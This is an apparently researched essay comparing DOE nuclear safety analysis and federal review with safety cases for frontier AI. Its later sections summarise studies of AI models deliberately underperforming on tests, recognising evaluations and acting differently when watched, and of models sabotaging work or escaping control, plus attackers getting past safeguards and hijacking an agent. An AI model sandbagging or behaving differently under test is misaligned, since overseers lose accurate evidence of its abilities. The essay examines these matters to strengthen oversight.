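The contractor first assembles a team of hazard analysts, engineers who know the facility's systems, and people who operate the process. They list the hazardous materials and energy sources by quantity, form, and location, using the largest quantities the process could hold. They can leave out ordinary workplace dangers, such as hot surfaces and falling objects, unless these could cause a release of hazardous material. For example, household-voltage wiring stays on the list if it could start a fire near plutonium.

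For each event that could start an accident, the team estimates the harm and the likelihood twice. For the "unmitigated" estimate, the team assumes that sprinklers and filters do nothing and that no operator steps in. It may count on a passive feature, such as a strong container, only if the feature would survive the accident, and it must then protect that assumption with a suitable control. For the "mitigated" estimate, the team includes the controls. Without separate estimates, a contractor could call an accident minor because a filter would contain it, and then neglect the filter because the accident was minor.

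The likelihood estimates are rough. The U.S. Department of Energy sorts accidents into four bands by their chance of happening in a year, from more than one in a hundred to less than one in a million, and does not require a probabilistic calculation. One simple scheme it offers assigns a probability of one in ten to a human error and one in a hundred to an independent equipment failure.

A contractor cannot exclude an accident that begins in the facility's own operations merely because it looks very unlikely. It must show that the accident is physically impossible or would require many unlikely human errors that nobody would have a reason or motive to make. The analyst has to consider a wide range of motives "short of intent to cause harm", so this part of the analysis leaves out sabotage, which DOE covers through separate security requirements. An AI program that copied the method would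 have to include intentional harm, because the main dangers it needs to study include deliberate misuse by people and, possibly, harmful action by the model itself.

The team selects a small number of scenarios from the full list for detailed calculation. In a new facility, these are the design basis accidents, which designers use to decide what the controls must withstand. Many older buildings never had a suitable set, so their contractors choose "evaluation basis accidents" from the hazard analysis instead.

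One severe fire can represent many smaller ones if the same controls address them all. DOE illustrates the limit of this shortcut with four possible explosions. Three are alike and share the same controls, so the worst can represent all three. The fourth is slightly smaller but has a different cause and different controls, so it needs its own analysis. A contractor that studied only the largest explosion could miss the controls that prevent the fourth.

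### From a fire to a dose

For each selected accident, the contractor calculates the source term, the amount of radioactive material that escapes in a form people can inhale. It multiplies five factors:

Source term = material at risk × damage ratio × airborne release fraction × respirable fraction × leak path factor

Suppose a fire breaks out in a workshop holding 10 kilograms of plutonium metal, and the metal ignites, melts and spills from its containers. The release values for such a fire come from the U.S. Department of Energy's *Airborne Release Fractions/Rates and Respirable Fractions for Nonreactor Nuclear Facilities* (1994), a handbook that compiles decades of experiments.

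| Factor | Meaning | Value in this fire |
|---|---|---|
| Material at risk | Plutonium that the fire could reach | 10,000 g |
| Damage ratio | Share of it that the fire actually affects | 1 |
| Airborne release fraction | Share of the affected plutonium that becomes airborne | 0.01 |
| Respirable fraction | Share of the airborne plutonium in particles small enough to inhale, about 10 micrometers or less | 1 |
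| Leak path factor | Share of those particles that gets out of the building | 1 without filters |

The product is 100 grams. A second formula turns this release into a dose:

Dose = source term × χ/Q × breathing rate × dose coefficient

The term χ/Q ("chi over Q") describes how much the wind dilutes the plume on its way to a person. DOE places an imaginary adult at the site boundary, usually at the point of highest exposure. Here the boundary is 1 kilometer away, and the air is stable with a wind of 1 meter per second, which DOE permits as an assumption when a site has no representative weather data. The usual plume equation then gives a χ/Q of about 6.8 × 10⁻⁴ seconds per cubic meter. DOE's breathing rate is 3.3 × 10⁻⁴ cubic meters per second, so the person inhales:

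100 g × 6.8 × 10⁻⁴ × 3.3 × 10⁻⁴ = 22.4 millionths of a gram

The dose coefficient converts the inhaled amount into the dose the body receives over the following 50 years. The fire produces plutonium oxide, which dissolves slowly in the lungs. For plutonium in this form, the International Commission on Radiological Protection's figures work out to about 3.7 million rem per gram. The dose is therefore about 83 rem, more than three times DOE's evaluation guideline of 25 rem.

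Now suppose fans draw all the smoke through a bank of high-efficiency filters that stops 99.9 percent of the particles. The leak path factor falls from 1 to 0.001, the release from 100 grams to 0.1 gram, and the dose to about 0.08 rem. That dose is about 1/300 of the guideline, but it holds only if the fans and filters keep working in the heat and soot.

### Which inputs the contractor chooses

The contractor has some influence over every factor except the breathing rate. The table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the others the same as in the fire without filters.

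| Change | Dose at the boundary |
|---|---|
| None | 83 rem |
| The molten metal burns without being disturbed | 2 rem |
| Only a quarter of the metal burns | 21 rem |
| The room holds 3 kg of metal instead of 10 kg | 25 rem |
| The plutonium is in a form that dissolves faster in the lungs | 260 rem |
| The boundary is 2 km away | 27 rem |
| Filters stop 99.9 percent of the particles | 0.08 rem |
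| The same filters work, but 5 percent of the smoke escapes through doors | 4 rem |

The last two rows differ by a factor of about 50, although the filters are equally good in both. With filters this efficient, the dose depends mostly on how much smoke bypasses them, so a contractor that tested the filters carefully but guessed at the leakage through doors would have measured the less important quantity.

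The U.S. Department of Energy (DOE) limits the contractor's choice of inputs. The damage ratio must be 1 unless an applicable standard or a technical argument supports a lower value. The contractor must use the handbook's upper values for release unless it can justify others. It must also use five years of weather records or justify using fewer, and calculate the dose for unfavorable rather than average conditions. DOE also forbids some tricks, such as choosing a time and wind speed that keep the plume from reaching the person at the boundary.

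The amount of material at risk is the contractor's most straightforward choice, since halving the plutonium halves the dose. But the contractor can use the lower amount in the analysis only if it then keeps the plutonium in the room within that limit.

Choosing the right row of the handbook has a larger effect. If nothing disturbs the burning plutonium, the airborne release fraction is 0.0005 and the respirable fraction is 0.5, which together make the release 40 times smaller. The dose falls from 83 rem to 2 rem, and the building may no longer need the strongest class of controls. The contractor must therefore judge whether the trays and shelves would hold the molten metal still during a fire.

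These values rest on few experiments. The figure for undisturbed metal comes largely from a 1966 report by Jofu Mishima, who burned four pieces of plutonium weighing between 455 grams and 1.77 kilograms. Among the three unalloyed pieces, the fraction that became airborne varied by a factor of about 125, and the handbook, which Mishima helped prepare, uses roughly the highest result. The figure for disturbed metal comes from British work published in 1970, in which ignited droplets fell down a tube 75 centimeters tall, a height limited by the size of the glovebox.

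The handbook acknowledges such weaknesses. It says it is unknown whether its upper values would cover 90 percent or 99.9 percent of real releases, and it advises against building statistical distributions on them. The data had "never been intended to be used as absolute proof of anything". The handbook calls it a misuse to refine the fractions to justify less demanding filter tests, or to argue that a dose below the guideline is a complete safety basis (U.S. Department of Energy 1994).

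### The evaluation guideline and the choice of controls

DOE uses the 25-rem guideline to decide how strong the controls must be, and does not treat it as an acceptable dose. It equals the federal guideline for emergency workers who are saving lives and is five times the usual annual limit for a radiation worker. It is well below the dose that would kill someone within days or weeks. DOE values it mainly as a common benchmark, since sites would otherwise use different thresholds.

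If the unmitigated dose at the boundary is above 25 rem, the contractor must apply safety-class controls that prevent the accident or bring the dose below the guideline. Between 5 and 25 rem, the contractor should consider such controls and explain its decision. This range allows for uncertainty in the calculation. At 83 rem, the workshop fire clearly needs a safety-class control.

Safety-significant controls protect workers, protect the public from toxic chemicals, or add an important extra layer of defense. For workers elsewhere on the site, the radiation threshold is an unmitigated dose of 100 rem at 100 meters. The dose from the workshop fire would exceed 200 rem there, so it needs safety-significant controls too, although one piece of equipment may serve both purposes.

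DOE wants contractors to first reduce the amount of hazardous material. After that, it prefers equipment to rules, passive equipment to equipment that needs power or moving parts, and preventing accidents to limiting their damage. In the workshop, the contractor would first ask whether it needs 10 kilograms of metal in one room. Fire-resistant containers would come next, followed by automatic fire suppression, and then fans and filters. A rule against leaving flammable material near the metal would rank last. A contractor that relies on a rule when suitable equipment is available must give a technical reason. It also needs several independent layers of protection, so that safety does not depend on any one of them.

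A contractor may still seek approval for an existing facility if no practical controls can bring the calculated dose below the 25 rem guideline, as happened at the Los Alamos plutonium facility over calculated earthquake doses. The contractor must identify the accidents that could exceed the guideline, estimate their likelihood and consequences, and explain why it rejected other available controls. It must also describe any planned improvements and update this account every year until the problem is solved.

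### Technical safety requirements

A safety analysis protects people only if the facility operates as the analysts assumed. Section 830.205 therefore requires the contractor to derive technical safety requirements from the analysis, get DOE's approval before using or changing them, and report any violation of them.

| Requirement | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Safety limit | Keeps a process away from the point where a barrier could fail | Maximum hydrogen concentration in a tank that an explosion could rupture |
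| Limiting control setting | Triggers an alarm or protective action before the process reaches a safety limit | Hydrogen reading at which the process shuts down |
| Limiting condition for operation | Sets the lowest equipment performance at which work may continue | Minimum performance of the workshop's fans and filters |
| Surveillance requirement | Checks that equipment still performs as required | Regular filter tests |
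| Administrative control | Sets a rule for people to follow | Limit of 10 kg of plutonium metal in the workshop |
| Design feature | Protects a passive part from unapproved changes | The workshop's fire-resistant walls |

The type of requirement determines what the contractor does when something goes wrong. If the filters fail during normal operation, no plutonium escapes, so the contractor follows the steps written for that case, which may include stopping work. Exceeding a safety limit is more serious. The contractor must bring the facility to a safe, stable condition and, under the appendix that FindLaw reproduces, should need DOE's authorization to restart.

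The rule lets a contractor break a requirement only in an emergency, to protect people or the environment from imminent and significant harm when the contractor sees no compliant way to do so. A person with designated authority must approve the action, and the contractor must report it to DOE as soon as practicable.

### Safety cases for AI

The AI counterpart of the documented safety analysis is the safety case. Operators of offshore platforms, railways and British nuclear plants wrote safety cases long before AI developers did. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli, Krueger and colleagues, 2024) sets out the main arguments a developer could make that an advanced model is safe. It also discusses relying on the advice of other, trustworthy AI systems, but safety cases today rest mainly on three other arguments.

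#### The model lacks the capability

A developer may argue that a model could not cause a catastrophe even if someone tried to make it. This resembles DOE's unmitigated analysis because the argument does not rely on safeguards. *Safety Case Template for Frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl, Schuett and colleagues, 2024) sets out the steps of this argument for cyberattacks. The developer describes how an attacker could use the model to cause serious harm, chooses test tasks that represent the difficult steps, and shows that the model fails them even with good tools and expert help. The argument does not hold if the tasks leave out an easier route to that harm, or if the testers get less from the model than an attacker would.

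OpenAI made a demanding version of this argument in August 2025, when it released gpt-oss, a model whose weights (the learned numbers that make it work) anyone can download. Users can train the safeguards out of such a model, so OpenAI's researchers did it first. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how they trained gpt-oss to be as capable as they could make it in biology and hacking. The resulting model still performed worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" level of danger.

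Outside experts, including the evaluation group METR, reviewed the method, and OpenAI published which of their recommendations it had adopted and which it had not. OpenAI's test comes closer than most to assuming that every active control has failed. But the comparison shows only that gpt-oss was less dangerous than a model OpenAI had judged acceptable, so any mistake in that judgment would carry over.

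#### The safeguards hold

When a developer can no longer show that a model lacks a dangerous capability, it can argue that its safeguards will stop people from using that capability. Anthropic reached this point with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. In one trial, participants planning how to acquire a biological weapon averaged 63 percent with the model's help and 25 percent with only the internet. Anthropic could not rule out that the model needed stronger protection, so it released the model with additional security and with classifiers, separate AI systems that block dangerous requests and answers.

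A safeguard's failure rate is the nearest AI equivalent of the leak path factor. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer might estimate a safeguard's effect. Hired attackers try to get past the safeguards while the developer records how much time and effort they need. The developer then uses these measurements to model how many real attackers would give up and how much harm the rest could do. This gives reviewers a calculation to check, though many of its inputs are expert guesses.

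AI safeguards also fail differently from filters that trap smoke from a fire, because people look for ways around a safeguard. Once one person finds a way, others can copy it within hours, and the share of dangerous requests that gets through may jump from almost none to most. A developer would need to measure how quickly it can detect and repair such a failure, as well as how often attackers succeed.

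#### The model can be trusted

A developer may instead argue that a model would not try to cause harm even if it had the ability and the opportunity. The evidence for this comes from the model's behavior in tests, how the developer trained it, and research into its internal workings. Nuclear safety analysis has no equivalent argument because nuclear material has no intentions.

Anthropic's *Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025) shows how developers combine this argument with the others. It considered ways Claude Opus 4 might undermine its developer or users, such as doing poor safety research on purpose, planting flaws in code, or escaping the company's control. Anthropic argued that the model probably had no consistent harmful goals, had limited ability to act on any undetected, and worked under some monitoring. It concluded that the risk of such actions contributing to a catastrophe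 was very low but not completely negligible.

METR reviewed the report and agreed with this conclusion, although it disagreed with parts of the reasoning. Its agreement is some evidence for the conclusion, because METR saw material that the public did not. But two reviewers can both accept "very low" when one means a chance of one in a thousand and the other means one in a million. DOE's likelihood bands would reveal that disagreement, though they would not make either estimate more accurate.

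Any of these arguments could produce binding operating limits, as a documented safety analysis does. If a safety case depends on only vetted staff using a model, the model having no internet access, or a monitor checking its work, the contractor should have to stop when that condition no longer holds. No federal rule currently requires this.

### A unit of harm and a handbook

DOE can use rem as a common unit to compare a fire, a spill and an earthquake and decide which needs the strongest controls. AI developers report test scores, the extra help a model gives a novice, or the hours an expert needs to defeat a safeguard. These measures cannot be added together, and none of them is an amount of harm.

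Laws such as California's SB 53 offer possible units for measuring harm. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk partly by whether one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. It is difficult to get from a test result to an estimate of such an outcome. For a biological attack, a developer would need to estimate how many people would try, how many of them would succeed only because of the model, how many would get past the safeguards, and how much harm each success would cause. Nobody has compiled measured values for these factors as DOE did for plutonium fires, and researchers cannot ethically run the full experiment.

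AI analysts also have fewer accidents to learn from. The U.S. Department of Energy's handbook quotes an NRC comparison between reactors and plants that process nuclear material. The plants mostly have familiar industrial accidents, such as fires, leaks and chemical explosions, so analysts can draw on a great deal of experience. The NRC wrote that engineers had only theory for the worst imaginable reactor accidents. Developers have begun to report smaller AI incidents, but analyzing a catastrophe caused by AI is still closer to the reactor case.

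### When the system affects the evidence

Plutonium burns the same way whether or not anyone is measuring it, but an AI model may behave differently when it recognizes a test or when a high score would work against its goals.

Meinke, Schoen, Scheurer and colleagues (2024) showed in *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* that a model can fail a test on purpose. They gave models multiplication questions in two settings. In one, the model read a document that gave it a reason to score well. In the other, the document said that developers would remove the model's arithmetic skill if it answered more than half the questions correctly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 99 percent right in the first setting and 34 percent in the second.

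The finding does not show that the model was trying to hide dangerous abilities. The drop coincided with ethical doubts about the work, and OpenAI thought a model might reasonably have openly refused some of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors. The company did not find the exact cause, although the gap grew during reinforcement learning. For a safety case, however, the cause matters less than the concealment. A contractor that used such a model to build its tests could unknowingly get weak ones, which would make the next model look safer.

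Models can often recognize tests, which is a separate problem. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins, Pimpale and colleagues (2025) asked models to tell test transcripts from records of real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. This matters because models do not always behave the same way in tests and in real use. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya, Balesni and colleagues (2025) found that models covertly misbehaved less often when they reasoned that they were being tested.

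Of the three arguments, this most weakens the argument that a model can be trusted, because the evidence for it is largely good behavior in tests. Evidence that a model lacks a capability is somewhat more reliable, since testers can train the model on the dangerous task itself, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and this training makes it harder for the model to keep failing on purpose. Tests of safeguards that use human attackers depend less on the model's cooperation, unless the safeguard is itself a model that behaves differently under test.

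### The reply from nuclear history

Defenders of AI safety cases can answer that nuclear analysts also started with little data. Experiments on airborne releases began in the 1960s, when the weapons plants had been running for about two decades, and DOE did not publish its handbook until 1994. Some of the handbook's values still rest on tests that burned only a few pieces of metal, and DOE describes the selection of safety controls as "judgment-based". To make up for the missing data, analysts used bounding assumptions, which are values pessimistic enough that the real accident should not be worse.

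This is a good reply to the lack of data. An AI contractor could likewise assume that the attacker is skilled, the safeguards fail and the model is somewhat more capable than its test scores suggest. If the outcome is still tolerable, the missing numbers do not matter much.

But a nuclear analyst's worst case has an upper limit, set by the facility's inventory of material. If every gram in the workshop became airborne, respirable and free to leave the building, the calculated dose would be about 8,300 rem, and removing half the plutonium would halve it. A model whose weights are public has no fixed inventory, because anyone can copy it. A contractor-run program could create one by limiting how many copies run, who can use them, and which tools and networks they can reach. The worst-case calculation would then start from a finite quantity, and the limits could become operating requirements.

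Bounding assumptions help less when the model influences the evidence. Mishima's results varied widely, but more experiments of the same kind would have narrowed the uncertainty. If a model recognizes a type of test, repeating it a thousand times may produce the same misleading answer and make it look more precise. Matched tests, like the ones with multiplication questions, are a partial remedy. Giving a model the same work under two descriptions can reveal a difference in performance even when nobody knows its true ability. The method works only if the model does not recognize that the two tasks are paired.

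## Federal review and the decision to approve

The contractor sends its finished safety analysis and technical safety requirements to DOE, where federal staff review them under *Review and Approval of Nuclear Facility Safety Basis and Safety Design Basis* (DOE-STD-1104, 2016). This technical standard is mainly a guide to running a review. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission gives its reviewers a detailed plan for judging reactor applications, but DOE leaves most technical questions to the review team. The value of an approval therefore depends a great deal on who is on the team.

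### Who may approve

The headquarters official in charge of a facility's program, usually an assistant secretary or someone of similar rank, has primary responsibility for the facility's safety basis. That official can delegate the approval decision to a safety basis approval authority, often the head of the local field office. Delegating it to anyone below the field office's most senior program officer or that person's deputy requires the agreement of a Central Technical Authority, a senior official who oversees nuclear safety across a group of programs. Each delegation has stated limits and an end date, and DOE reviews it every two years. Cases outside the limits go back to the official who made the delegation.

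An approval authority in a field office must qualify as a Senior Technical Safety Manager and complete a one-week course in nuclear leadership. These qualifications suit a manager who weighs specialists' advice, but they do not make that manager an expert in particular hazards such as plutonium fires. The nuclear energy office, which is responsible for reactor research, has a looser rule on delegation. DOE policy P 420.2 lets the approval authority delegate that power further down in writing.

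The same approval authority typically oversees both the contractor's preparation of the safety basis and the federal review. To keep the two apart, DOE advises the approval authority to appoint a separate review team whose leader had no part in preparing the documents. The leader still reports to the approval authority, who answers to the program that wants the facility running.

### The review team and its comments

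The team leader writes a review plan with the scope, criteria, staff and schedule, and the contractor gets a copy. Simple updates may not need a plan, and a small review may need only one reviewer. A larger team must be able to judge hazard analysis, accident analysis and the choice of controls. For a complex review, such as one for a new facility, at least one member must meet DOE's qualification standard for nuclear safety specialists. The leader can borrow people from headquarters or other field offices.

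Reviewers may see drafts and discuss problems while the contractor is still writing. DOE accepts that, as both owner and regulator, it cannot fully separate the two sides. But it forbids reviewers from making informal requests, because contractors tend to treat any remark from a reviewer as a condition of approval. A reviewer who in effect designs a control would also be approving their own work.

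DOE tightened its handling of comments because reviewers used to send contractors large numbers of them without having to justify them, and contractors had to resolve them all, even those that contradicted each other. Now a reviewer should give a technical reason why an issue matters to safety, and the team leader decides whether to send it to the contractor as a "significant issue" that needs a written answer. In the plutonium workshop described earlier, a reviewer might doubt that the trays would hold molten metal still during a fire. That doubt would easily qualify as a significant issue, because the calculated dose would rise from 2 rem to 83 rem if the trays failed.

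The contractor proposes a written resolution, which the leader passes to the reviewer who raised the issue. If the reviewer does not reply in time or cannot justify an objection, the leader may accept the resolution. Either side can appeal to the approval authority, and neither has a veto. The leader must record dissenting views, but the approval authority can sign the safety evaluation report even if a minority of reviewers recommended against approval. An employee who still disagrees can use a separate DOE process for differing professional opinions.

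Requiring reviewers to give reasons protects a contractor from arbitrary demands, but it could silence a reviewer whose worry is that evidence is missing. DOE partly avoids this by counting the omission of required material as a significant issue. AI reviewers would need the same right to object to omissions, because they will often be able to show that nobody has tested a model properly but not that it is dangerous.

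### What the reviewers must conclude

The legal test is whether the safety basis gives "reasonable assurance of adequate protection" of workers, the public and the environment. To reach that conclusion, the approval authority must find a technical justification in seven areas:

- basic information about the site, the facility and its work
- the hazard and accident analyses
- defense in depth, meaning several independent layers of protection
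- safety equipment
- specific administrative controls, which are rules for staff that matter as much as safety equipment
- the derivation of the technical safety requirements
- safety programs such as training and fire protection

Reviewers begin with the basic information, because a mistake there can invalidate the rest. For example, if a spent fuel store will also cut up fuel elements, DOE would not accept an analysis that covered only storage. Reviewers then check that the contractor had valid reasons for its release fractions and weather assumptions, and should expect more detailed reasons the further a value is from DOE's defaults. Finally, they trace each important control from the accident that requires it to the operating limit that protects it. They may walk through the building to confirm that the description is broadly right, but they do not normally verify the layout in detail.

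The safety evaluation report becomes part of the safety basis once the approval authority signs it. DOE intends the report to summarize the contractor's reasoning and does not expect reviewers to do a "total reanalysis". They may do "limited" independent checks, for instance when they doubt the original analysis, when the risks are significant, or when the overall conclusion depends on one calculation.

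This method is good at finding gaps and contradictions. It is less good at catching an error that the contractor makes consistently, because a wrong assumption can pass unchanged from the accident analysis into the controls and operating limits. Reviewers of annual updates normally look only at what has changed since the last approval, so they may also miss a mistake that the first team missed.

### Approving, adding conditions or sending it back

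| Decision | When it fits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | The analysis is adequate in all seven areas | An unnoticed error becomes part of the approved safety basis |
| Approve with conditions | The analysis is sound, but a specific gap needs a temporary measure or a directed change | The temporary measure stays in place for years |
| Return early | Basic information is missing, or an initial check finds serious faults | The contractor loses time, though less than after a full review |
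| Reject after full review | The hazard or accident analysis has major errors, or conditions cannot repair the controls | The delay is long, and pressure to approve is strongest |

A typical condition requires staff to watch for fires until the contractor installs a fire barrier that the analysis relies on. Conditions let useful work start while the contractor closes the gap. Each condition must have a closure date or milestone, and the contractor must track it through a documented process. DOE does not allow conditions to excuse a violation of law or make up for a fundamentally flawed analysis. A large number of conditions is a sign that the contractor should correct the analysis first.

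In practice, rejection also means returning the documents for more work. DOE's standard has no final refusal that would force a contractor to abandon the project. This is reasonable for a nuclear facility, because engineers can usually add a control or reduce the amount of material. But a reviewer of an AI model might conclude that no available safeguard makes it safe enough, and would find it hard to act on that conclusion if the procedure allowed only another round of revision.

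### When the dose stays above 25 rem

For new facilities and major modifications, DOE must ensure that the design prevents each design basis accident or keeps the dose at the site boundary below the 25-rem evaluation guideline. Only an existing facility with no workable way to get below the guideline can be an exception.

The headquarters program official, not the field office, must personally decide whether to approve such an exception. The official must first get the Central Technical Authority's agreement and consult DOE's environment, health and safety office. This restriction covers only documents about the accident above the guideline, so a field official can still approve unrelated changes at the same facility.

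Reviewers check the contractor's account of each such accident and compare a best-estimate calculation with the pessimistic one to see how cautious the main result is. The contractor must compare the facility's risk with DOE's safety objectives and explain why the risk is acceptable, given the costs and benefits of the alternatives to the public.

DOE expects planned improvements when, roughly, the dose is more than two to three times the guideline, the facility has more than one to three years of work left, and the accident is likelier than once in a million years. Suppose controls in the old workshop could reduce the fire's dose only from 83 rem to 60 rem, which is 2.4 times the guideline. If the workshop has ten years of work ahead, it should have a plan for improvement.

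An AI program could adopt this kind of escalation even without a unit like the rem. If safeguards could not meet the program's usual standard, the decision would move to a named senior official, who could not delegate it and would need a second official's agreement. The senior official would be closer to the political pressure for results, so the second official should not report to the first.

### How many reviewers there are

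Staffing figures give an indirect measure of DOE's capacity to review. NNSA had about 1,800 federal employees supervising more than 55,000 contractor workers, according to FEDmanager's *NNSA Must Budget for More Staff*. That is about one federal employee for every 30 contractor workers, and most of the 1,800 don't work on nuclear safety. The agency's budget plans through fiscal 2026 were about 200 positions short of the number identified in a 2020 workforce study.

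The office that cleans up old nuclear sites has lost more of its staff. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) counted 36 nuclear engineers there in October 2023, 56 percent of whom would be eligible to retire by 2030. GAO's *Nuclear Waste Cleanup* (2026) reports an overall vacancy rate of 45 percent at the office at the end of fiscal 2025, up from 17 percent in the 2024 report. Almost half the vacancies were in mission-critical jobs such as nuclear safety specialist. Officials told the auditors in December 2025 that 59 positions especially important to safety were vacant and that overwork raised concerns about safe operations, according to the American Nuclear Society's *GAO*. Many of these jobs take a year or more of training, so new hires cannot quickly replace the staff who left.

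The Safety Board has raised the same concern about the weapons sites. In July 2025 it asked DOE to explain within 30 days how a smaller, reorganized department would ensure nuclear safety (ExchangeMonitor, *DNFSB wants to know how smaller DOE will ensure safety*, 2025). In late May 2026, the Los Alamos field office had about 75 percent of its planned staff, and managers expected to lose several more people within months, many of them involved in safety oversight (DNFSB, *Los Alamos National Laboratory Resident Inspectors Activity Report*, 2026). The staffing plan predated the site's faster pace of work, so the real shortage was larger. In April, NNSA's administrator announced plans to hire about 100 federal employees across the agency (Salem, *NNSA Williams*, 2026).

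During the fiscal 2026 lapse in federal funding, NNSA furloughed most of its federal workforce while its contractors continued nuclear operations, as DNFSB (2026) noted in a letter to the energy secretary. Each field office decided which of its positions to keep staffed. A funding lapse in an AI program could likewise furlough reviewers while developers kept working, unless the law suspended scaling until the reviewers returned.

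DOE has had few independent reviewers to rely on. GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (2008) examined oversight of the more than 200 high-hazard nuclear facilities that contractors ran at the time. When DOE created a central safety and security office in 2006, it decided that the office did not need to help review safety bases because the program offices already reviewed them. GAO disagreed, arguing that the central office had to be more involved because no outside body regulated these facilities. DOE responded in part by improving the office's database for tracking safety bases, which GAO accepted as meeting one of its recommendations.

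DOE's Office of Enterprise Assessments took over the independent inspections in 2014. Its inspectors examine selected safety bases and can issue findings that a site must correct, but approval does not require their consent. They can therefore expose a weak review, often after the program office has relied on it.

### The complaint that reviews are slow

Laboratories and weapons plants have long argued that federal reviewers take up time without improving safety. In 2014 a panel created by Congress and led by Norman Augustine and Richard Mies criticized NNSA for checking its contractors' work transaction by transaction. In 2022 the Enhanced Mission Delivery Initiative, a group of senior people from NNSA and its contractors, urged the agency to simplify its requirements and leave more decisions to the contractors. DOE has itself described unjustified and contradictory comments in safety basis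 reviews, which supports at least part of the complaint about those reviews.

DOE aims to finish reviewing annual updates within 90 to 120 days and allows longer for complicated facilities such as the High Flux Isotope Reactor at Oak Ridge. Its standard sets no fixed time for reviewing a new facility. Officials must maintain an up-to-date public database of each facility's safety basis status, but the standard does not require them to count returned submissions or record how reviews changed the controls. A contractor can point to the months a review took, but without those records the reviewer has no comparable measure of how much the review reduced the likelihood of accidents.

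Judging by the staffing figures, a shortage of staff may also delay reviews. GAO linked workforce problems at the cleanup office to delays, cost overruns and accidents. If a review takes six months because one specialist is covering three jobs, shortening the standard will help less than hiring two more specialists. An AI program could avoid part of this argument about the causes of delay by recording, from its first review, how long each stage took and what the contractor changed as a result.

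### What DOE changed in August 2026

The department has recently tried to reduce the burden by rewriting its internal directives. The first phase revised or canceled about 58, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Rebranded DOE initiative meant to review operation at national labs* (2026). One of the new versions is DOE's *Facility Safety* (2026), Order 420.1D, which the deputy secretary approved on 5 August.

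The new order still requires federal staff to follow the review procedure in DOE-STD-1104-2016. DOE (2015) made an earlier edition of that standard mandatory by amending the previous order. The new order also gives the approval authority 14 days to decide on a substantially complete request for an exemption from the order, a limit DOE (2025) had already set in its standard for test reactors. The deadline does not apply to the safety basis itself, and the order does not treat a late answer as consent. But an exemption can matter as much as an approval, because the approval authority may excuse a facility from having multiple controls against a release.

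The approval authority may also accept alternatives to the standards in the order, and those standards include DOE-STD-1104, the review procedure. Read literally, this allows the official who must follow that procedure to approve a different one. Contractors must also now reassess earthquakes, floods and other natural hazards at least every 20 years instead of every 10. If the new average estimate is within one standard deviation of the old one, they need not evaluate the facility further.

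The old version remains in force at a site until DOE changes that site's contract. Fermilab, the physics laboratory near Chicago, had the new order in its contract by 18 August. DOE had promised the Safety Board a separate order on nuclear safety by December 2024 and then by March 2025, but still had not delivered it in October 2025, according to Summers and Lee (2025). In February 2026, the Board's list of DOE directives still gave no issue date for a planned order on safety bases.

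Part 830 has been more stable. DOE last amended it in 2020, partly to improve the approval of facility modifications, and no further amendment or proposal is known since June 2026. In May, DOE's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026) proposed expiry dates for many of the department's regulations but left out Part 830. DOE reasoned that the government's cover for nuclear accidents depends on these safety rules and that contractors might refuse work without that cover. After receiving objections, DOE withdrew a parallel version that would have taken effect in July, but the proposal remains open, according to Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026). Tying an AI program's liability cover to its approval rule could give contractors a similar reason to defend the rule.

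### Who could review an AI developer's case

The nearest American candidate is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which develops measurements and standards and has no general power to regulate. CAISI tests models for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology. Congress allowed it up to $10 million in fiscal 2024, and its technical staff probably still numbered in the dozens in 2025.

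CAISI gets access to unreleased models through agreements with developers, beginning with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. It cannot compel a company to hand over a model, disclose test results or delay a release. Neither the June 2026 executive order nor the Commerce Department's use of export controls gave it these powers. CAISI can therefore advise on a decision much as a DOE review team does, but there is no approval authority above it whose signature the developer needs.

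Britain's AI Security Institute is larger. It has had about £66 million a year, roughly eight times the American figure for 2024, and more than 100 technical staff, some from leading AI companies. By the end of 2025 it had tested more than 30 models. Like its American counterpart, it depends on voluntary access and has no legal power to stop a release.

OpenAI's work with both institutes in 2025 shows what outside reviewers can add. CAISI's testers found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a system that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with a way of hijacking the agent could take control of the session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The British institute tested safeguards against biological misuse and sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. For that work, OpenAI gave the testers versions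 of its models that did not refuse harmful requests, let them switch off some safeguards, and showed them the reasoning of its internal safety monitor.

Without that access, the testers could have attacked only the finished product and would have had trouble telling which layer of protection had failed. But OpenAI decided what to share. A federal reviewer whose access depended on the developer's goodwill would have a reason to keep criticism mild.

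DOE's practice of limited checking would suit AI poorly. DOE's standard suggests independent checks if the risks are significant or the conclusion depends on one analysis, and both will usually be true of a frontier model. A model may behave differently when it recognizes a test, so a reviewer who reads only the developer's summary could approve a misleading result. The reviewer needs the developer's full test records, including abandoned tests and poor scores, and must be able to run tests that the developer has not seen. To check a claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability, the reviewer must also be able to train the model further in that ability, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. This requires access to the weights, secure computers and enough time.

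Government reviewers have some knowledge that companies lack. NNSA helped Anthropic test whether its models revealed dangerous nuclear information, a question the company could not fully judge without access to classified facts. DOE's laboratories could supply similar experts in biology and computer security. But contractors run most of those laboratories, and several work with AI companies, so a federal AI review program would need to exclude reviewers with a stake in the result.

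Recruiting AI specialists will be harder. Ordinary federal salaries are capped at about $200,000 a year, and leading AI companies pay experienced researchers several times as much. Higher pay scales, temporary appointments, and a rule barring reviewers from evaluating a recent employer would help. A program could also hire outside evaluators for particular tests if the government chose and paid them and kept enough experts of its own to notice a bad test.

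## What happened at facilities that had been approved

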